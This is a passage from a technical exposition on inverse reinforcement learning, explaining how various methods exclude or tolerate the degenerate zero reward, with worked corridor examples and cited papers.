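Zhu and colleagues gave the program the times at which the reward moved, which makes the exact match in location less impressive. The expert collects the reward at the end of each segment, so an observer who knew those times could find the rewarded square by looking at where the segment ends. Finding the times is harder, and for that they refer to methods that detect change points or infer hidden intentions. Ties may account for some of the 6% of actions that didn't match, since most squares on an open grid have two equally short ways to a target.

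Restricting the program to visited states also affects the two-route example. The lower cell drops out, so moving down now counts as staying in the start cell, and the expert's route no longer has to beat the lower one. With R_max = 1 and λ between 2 and 2.8, the program returns the true reward. With λ below 0.8, it gives the upper cell −1, while the penalty leaves the lower cell at 0 because no constraint involves it. An agent trained on that reward in the full environment would take the lower route instead of the expert's upper one.

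Conflicts between several demonstrators need a different fix, because each person may be partly wrong. Kim and colleagues provide one by allowing each demonstrator a shortfall. Suppose one demonstrator in the corridor always goes right from state 0 and another always goes left. Under the reward (0, 0, 1), in their normalised units, the first earns 0.81 and the second earns 0. If the observer allows the second a shortfall of 0.81, this reward is not ruled out. A constant reward is not ruled out either, so the observer also needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

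In Kim and colleagues' test, each demonstrator on a 20 × 20 grid knew about only one of 20 portals. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the true optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the recorded actions together, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55. When the allowances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance.

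### Repairing the requirement

A margin requirement does not rule out the true reward if the observer applies it only where the expert has a preference. One way to do this is to treat every action the expert takes as acceptable and require a margin only over the rest. The observer then needs to see all of the expert's optimal actions, which eventually happens if the expert randomises among them but not if it always chooses the same one.

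Even a complete list may fail if the expert's choices in different states depend on each other. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether some reward makes all the policies in an acceptable set equally good and every other policy strictly worse. In one of their examples, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both. If the three acceptable policies are all optimal, the second action is optimal in each state, so taking it in both is optimal too. A traveller has such preferences if they will accept a detour on the way out or on the way back, but not on both.

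Abel and colleagues also consider a looser condition, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward that is lower for the second action in both states then works. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, in general, a reward meeting this looser condition exists exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies visits states and actions with the same frequencies as some mixture of unacceptable ones. To use either condition, the observer has to know which whole policies are acceptable, and separate lists of actions for each state don't contain that information.

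Another fix is to require margins only over behaviour known to be worse. In the two-route example, an observer who knows that going back to the start is a mistake can require a margin over that action alone. The hard-margin program then returns a reward of 0.53 for the goal and 0 elsewhere, which is the true reward up to scale.

The knowledge has to come from outside the expert's demonstration. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson note that failed attempts are often available, for instance when a person learns by trial and error, and that deliberate failures can be easier to produce than successes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* uses demonstrations ranked from better to worse. On a 16 × 16 grid with one feature per square, its policies consistently outperformed those of Abbeel and Ng's method by at least 20%, measured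 against the optimal policy.

Kim and colleagues take a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse than the demonstrators' policy, and choose the reward that gives the largest gap between the two. If no baseline is available, they suggest a policy that acts at random. With rewards that depend only on the state, this recovers the true reward in the two-route example. But if the observer mistakenly uses the lower route as the baseline, the same rule assigns a reward of 0.68 to the upper cell and 0.32 to the goal.

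They also describe a margin that applies only to actions no demonstrator took, which treats an action's absence from the demonstrations as evidence that it is bad. If nobody demonstrated the lower route, a margin of δ makes that route at least 0.19δ worse than optimal in their normalised units, so the tie disappears again. If a second demonstrator takes the lower route, the margin no longer applies to it.

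*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that, with enough outside information, the observer needn't choose margins. Suppose that for each action the optimal expert avoids in a state, exactly one other expert always takes it there, and that expert's shortfall is known exactly. The data then determine how much worse each avoided action is. For example, if a second traveller takes the lower route and is known to lose nothing by it, the observer can tell that the routes are tied.

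In maximum margin planning, the observer can assign zero loss to alternatives equivalent to the demonstration. The demonstration then only has to do at least as well as those alternatives, and the positive losses of other policies still rule out the zero reward. The table compares this requirement with the others for the expert who takes the upper route. The two rows with a loss use one feature per cell and a penalty weight small enough that the expert achieves every margin in full.

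| Requirement | Recovered reward (start, upper, lower, goal) |
|---|---|
| Margin of 1 over every alternative action | (0, 0, −1, 0.53) |
| Margin of 1 over going back only | (0, 0, 0, 0.53) |
| Largest gap to a random policy, as in Kim and colleagues | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Loss of 1 for each action that differs from the expert's | (−0.32, 0.41, −0.70, 0.61) |
| Loss of 1 for each move back to the start | (−0.22, −0.10, −0.10, 0.42) |

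When the loss counts every difference from the expert, the lower cell receives the lowest reward in the environment and the upper cell receives almost as much as the goal. The two cells receive the same reward when the loss counts only moves back to the start.

The same equality can appear if the features don't distinguish the two cells, for example because both are "road". No weights can then give the routes different rewards, so a positive loss on the lower route forces slack at least as large as that loss. Every other policy may fall short of its margin by the same amount without any extra penalty, which weakens the whole requirement. Setting the loss of the lower route to zero avoids this.

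However, to set the loss to zero, the observer has to know that the expert regards the two routes as equivalent, which is part of what the observer is trying to learn by recovering the reward. A symmetric map is some evidence of this, but the expert may have a reason to prefer the upper route that the map doesn't show. In that case the margin would be right, and a zero loss would wrongly allow the recovered reward to rate the routes equally.

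## Can zero be excluded without a margin?

A required margin rules out the true reward when the expert is indifferent between its chosen action and an alternative. Some methods avoid this by fixing the size of the reward instead, by assuming that the expert makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses, or by observing the expert in several tasks. Others keep zero as a candidate but choose a reward or policy so that zero does no harm.

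### Fixing the length of the reward

The condition ‖R‖₂ = 1 excludes the zero reward but allows constant rewards such as (1, 1, 1)/√3. Also requiring the rewards to sum to 0 excludes the constants. The reward (−2, 1, 1)/√6 still satisfies both conditions. It represents an expert who is indifferent between the last two states, and a strict margin would have ruled out that indifference.

However, the condition ‖R‖₂ = 1 isn't convex. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0) both have length 1 and make the expert optimal, but their midpoint, (−0.5, 0, 0.5), has length 0.71 and so violates the condition. Replacing the equality with ‖R‖₂ ≤ 1 makes the problem convex but allows zero reward again, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

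An observer can keep the problem linear by fixing one state's reward at 0 and another's at 1, with all other rewards in between. This produces Amin and Singh's standard form, but the observer has to solve a program for every ordered pair of states, which means 6 programs for the corridor and 65,280 for a 16 × 16 grid. The method assumes only that the expert's reward isn't constant, and every non-constant reward that makes the expert optimal remains a candidate.

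### Knowing which features are good

If the weights can't be negative, their L1 norm is their sum, so fixing the norm becomes a linear condition. Syed and Schapire (2007) use this condition in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They assume the observer knows whether each feature is good or bad and negates the bad ones, such as collisions, so that more of a feature never lowers the reward. The weights w are then nonnegative, and their sum is fixed at 1.

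They treat learning as a game between an apprentice, who picks a mixture ψ of policies, and an opponent, who picks the weights. The apprentice wants to beat the expert by as much as possible, and the opponent wants to prevent this:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

By the minimax theorem, v* is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent moves first, the apprentice can respond with an optimal policy for the chosen weights. That policy earns at least as much as the expert's, so v* is never negative.

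The apprentice's guaranteed gain over the expert can be positive when the signs are informative. Suppose the corridor expert tosses a coin to choose between always going right and always going left. Let one feature be −1 in state 0 and another be 1 in state 2. Always going right beats this expert by 4.5 on the first feature and by 4.05 on the second, so the apprentice gains at least 4.05 whatever the weights. These features also exclude constant rewards, since every permitted reward has the form (−w1, 0, w2) with w1 + w2 = 1.

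With one feature per state, constant rewards are allowed again, since equal weights give every state a reward of 1/3. Every policy's feature expectations sum to 10, so the apprentice can exceed the expert in one state only by falling below it in another. The value of the game is therefore 0, and the apprentice's best strategy is to match the expert exactly. The opponent's best strategies are all the permitted weights under which the expert is optimal, including the equal weights.

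Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts from equal weights. Each round, it finds an optimal policy for the current weights and then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. Suppose the expert always goes right, the observer plans 100 rounds, and the planner returns always-left in the first. The weights then become about (0.323, 0.334, 0.343). This reward is nearly constant, but the expert's policy is the only optimal one under it. The planner returns that policy in the remaining 99 rounds, and the weights stop changing because it matches the expert on every feature. The algorithm thus produces a good policy, although none of its rewards clearly favours state 2.

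When the signs are unknown, Syed and Schapire suggest entering each feature twice, once with each sign, and adding a feature that is always 0. This makes the zero reward possible again, since the opponent can put all the weight on the always-zero feature or split it equally between a feature and its negative.

### An expert whose mistakes depend on their cost

Ziebart and colleagues list all-zero weights among the degenerate solutions of earlier methods. In their maximum-entropy model, the probability of a path rises exponentially with its total reward. If the reward is zero, all paths are equally likely, which data can contradict.

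*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the version now in common use. The expert maximises its total reward plus a bonus for choosing unpredictably. In each state, the bonus is a noise level λ times the entropy of the expert's choice, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. This λ is unrelated to Ng and Russell's penalty weight. The word "causal" means the bonus counts only randomness in the expert's choices. A bonus for the randomness of whole paths would also favour actions with uncertain outcomes.

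Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing optimally, including future bonuses, and V(s) for the value of the state. The expert then takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

If every state offers the same number of actions, a zero reward makes the expert choose uniformly at random. In the corridor, ten moves to the right in a row then have a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the number of actions varies, the expert prefers states with more choices ahead. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, one branch of a road leads to a single route and the other splits into two. With equal rewards, each of the three routes has probability 1/3, so the driver takes the second branch two thirds of the time.

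In this model, the observer can estimate how much the expert prefers one action to another instead of having to require a margin. In the corridor,

Q(s, right) − Q(s, left) = λ log(π(right|s)/π(left|s))

Suppose the expert goes right with the same probability in states 0 and 2, and the reward depends only on the state. Then the logarithm for state 1 must be the sum of the logarithms for the other two states, as was true of the margins. If the expert's behaviour in state 1 fits this pattern, the reward is determined up to a constant; otherwise, no state reward explains the behaviour exactly. The table uses λ = 1 and sets r0 to 0.

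| Probability of going right in states 0 and 2 | Recovered reward | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | – |
| 0.9 | (0, 0.34, 2.69) | (0, 0.13, 1) |
| 0.99 | (0, 0.52, 5.62) | (0, 0.09, 1) |
| 0.999 | (0, 0.77, 8.44) | (0, 0.09, 1) |

Doubling λ doubles every reward in the table, because a noisier expert needs larger rewards to behave as consistently. Behaviour determines only the ratio of the reward to λ, so the observer's choice of λ sets the scale of the reward, as the number 1 does in a margin requirement. At λ = 0 the model becomes the original one, in which a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour.

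As the expert becomes more consistent, the rewards grow without limit. An expert who never goes left would need infinite rewards, and larger weights always fit a finite record of such an expert better. However, the shape of the reward converges to that of the hard-margin reward (−0.1, 0, 1), because equal probabilities in states 0 and 2 imply equal advantages there, as does a margin of 1 in both states.

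A penalty on the weights keeps them finite but can make zero the solution again. Gleave and Toyer derive the weights as Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each feature-matching constraint moves the policy away from maximum entropy. The weights are all zero if the maximum-entropy policy already has the expert's feature expectations. In the corridor, a uniformly random agent that starts in state 0 has feature expectations (4.36, 3.10, 2.54), while the expert who always goes right has (1, 0.9, 8.1). The largest difference is 5.56, in state 2. With λ = 1, an L1 penalty with a coefficient above 5.56 therefore makes all the reward weights zero.

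This threshold is easier to interpret than Ng and Russell's critical penalty because, as Ziebart and colleagues note, an L1 penalty has the same effect as allowing for bounded errors in the expert's feature expectations. If those errors could be as large as 5.56, the record would be consistent with a random agent, and zero reward would be a reasonable answer.

### What the noise model leaves open

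If rewards may depend on actions, frequencies leave much more undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards that produce a given policy are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected value of V in the next state)

where V can be any function of the state. The corridor has six action rewards and the observer learns one probability per state, so three numbers remain free. Setting V to 0 gives λ log π(a|s), which is another copy of the policy.

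Changes to V are called potential-based shaping. They add reward when the agent enters a state and subtract the same discounted amount when it leaves, so they don't affect its choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions and shows that rewards for moves the expert never makes are also undetermined.

The model also assumes that mistakes become rarer as they lose the expert more reward. If an expert chooses randomly between two equally good routes, the model rates them equally. But if the expert always takes the upper route out of habit, the model infers a preference that grows stronger with every trip. A margin requirement also creates a false preference in this case, but fixes its size in advance.

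Conflicting demonstrations are less of a problem, because every demonstration has some probability under the model. Maximum margin planning returned zero for one rightward and one leftward demonstration in the corridor. The maximum-entropy weights instead move towards a reward with the same shape as (0.9, 0, 1), under which staying in state 0 and walking to state 2 are equally good. They penalise state 1 because the demonstrations visit it much less than a random agent would. The demonstrators may not dislike state 1, however, since they may just have had different goals from each other.

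### Watching the same expert in several tasks

A second environment can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Shaping depends on where actions lead, so a change to the reward that has no effect in one environment may affect behaviour in another. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. Their result requires the same reward in both settings and a known noise level.

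*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for a reward with an L1 norm of at most 1 under which several experts in different environments are all nearly optimal. A zero reward meets the norm condition, but these experts also receive a bonus like the entropy bonus above. Under a zero reward they would only maximise that bonus, so an expert who does anything else is evidence against a zero reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the environments in which to watch an expert who receives such a bonus.

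These results don't apply to an expert who always takes the best action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such an expert's behaviour reveals which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find out by how much by adding a known reward. A person has an unknown reward θ that stays the same across tasks, such as a concern for other road users. Each task adds a known reward R, for example for parking successfully, and the person acts optimally for θ + R. The optimality condition becomes

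F_ai θ ≥ −F_ai R

The right-hand side can now be positive, in which case θ = 0 fails. If θ were zero, the person would do whatever the task rewards.

When the observer can choose the tasks, a binary search finds θ. In the environment that Amin, Jiang and Singh construct, each state has one action that stays there and one that leads permanently to a reference state with reward 0. Suppose that θ is 0.4 in state 2:

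1. With no task reward, the person stays, so θ is at least 0.
2. With a task reward of −0.5 in state 2, the person leaves, so θ is at most 0.5.
3. With a task reward of −0.25, the person stays, so θ is at least 0.25. This rules out zero, under which the person would have left.

Each task halves the interval. If θ is known to lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks narrow the interval to a width of 0.002. The observer searches every state at once, so the number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states.

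Only the constant remains undetermined, and fixing the reference state's reward at 0 determines it. The method also recovers the scale, because the task reward provides a unit. But the scale is correct only if the person counts the task reward in full. If the person gives it half its stated weight, the search converges to 0.8 instead of 0.4.

When the observer can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues count how often the agent surprises the person by acting noticeably worse than the person would have. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. After each surprise, the person demonstrates the right behaviour and the agent cuts the ellipsoid in half. If each entry of θ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the centre starts at zero, so the agent first assumes that the person cares only about the task. With three states and a tolerance of 0.1 in normalised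 value, the agent surprises the person at most 48 times, however the tasks are chosen.

If the same task repeats forever with no task reward, the agent never identifies θ or rules out zero. It can still copy the first demonstration and never surprise the person again, so a wrong reward does no damage until the task changes.

### Keeping zero on purpose

An observer can also report every reward that makes the expert optimal, which researchers call the feasible reward set. Kim and colleagues credit this approach to work by Metelli and colleagues from 2021 and 2023. For an optimal expert, the rewards in the states it visits have the form

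R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected value of V in the next state) − g(s, a)

where g is 0 for the expert's action and can be any nonnegative number for the others. This is the same as the formula of Cao and colleagues, except that −g(s, a) replaces λ log π(a|s). The noise model estimates this disadvantage from frequencies. For an optimal expert it can be anything, including 0, and setting both g and V to 0 gives the zero reward.

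The full set needs no assumption beyond the expert's optimality, and it keeps the true reward even where the expert is indifferent. But an agent in a new environment has to follow one policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, by Lazzati and Metelli, compares three ways of choosing it:

- Pick any reward from the set and plan with it. The reward may be zero, in which case the agent may do anything.
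- Choose the policy whose largest shortfall, over all the rewards in a bounded part of the set, is as small as possible. Every policy has a shortfall of 0 under the zero reward, so zero has no influence. This is safe but often hard to compute.
- Choose the policy with the smallest average shortfall. Zero has no influence here either, for the same reason.

The third choice, minimising the average shortfall, is easy to compute. A policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so this is the same as planning with the average reward, or centroid. In the corridor, the average of all state rewards between −1 and 1 that make the expert optimal is (−0.29, −0.24, 0.50). Shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is (0, 0.06, 1), which is close to (0, 0, 1) even though the set includes the zero reward, constant rewards and rewards that produce ties. If the corridor gains a shortcut from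 state 0 to state 2, an agent with this reward takes it.

The average depends on how the observer weights the candidates. Equal weights would lead the observer to expect, before seeing any behaviour, that the expert will head for one end. This is because about 32% of state rewards between −1 and 1 make always going right optimal, and by symmetry another 32% make always going left optimal. The other four policies that can be strictly optimal share the rest.

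Lazzati and Metelli correct this bias for rewards that may depend on actions. They bound the values and advantages instead of the rewards, so that every deterministic policy gets the same weight. In each visited state, the rescaled centroid for an optimal expert is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action, which is again the reward that copies the policy. When they reversed the effects of the arrow actions on a 10 × 10 grid, the resulting policy tended to repeat the expert's actions. The averaging excludes zero but, unlike restricting the corridor's rewards to states, adds no information about goals.

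In states that the record doesn't cover, the estimate gives every action the same reward. This locally degenerate reward is reasonable because the observer has no evidence about those states.

Under the maximum-entropy model, the centroid is log π(a|s), which is minus infinity for an action the expert never takes. Lazzati and Metelli therefore set a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.01, an action that never appears receives −4.6, and with 0.001 it receives −6.9. For a perfectly consistent expert, the minimum the observer picks therefore sets the gap between the chosen action and the others, just as a margin would.

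Other researchers choose one of the compatible rewards by a mathematical convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a normalisation that selects one reward from each family related by shaping. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares criterion weighted by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. If the expert is assumed to be optimal, the smallest compatible reward is always zero. Under the noise model, zero is compatible only with an expert who acts as an indifferent agent would, so a rule that favours small rewards can return zero only for such an expert. Belomestny and colleagues present their choice as a standard representative, since the expert's behaviour fits the other compatible rewards equally well.
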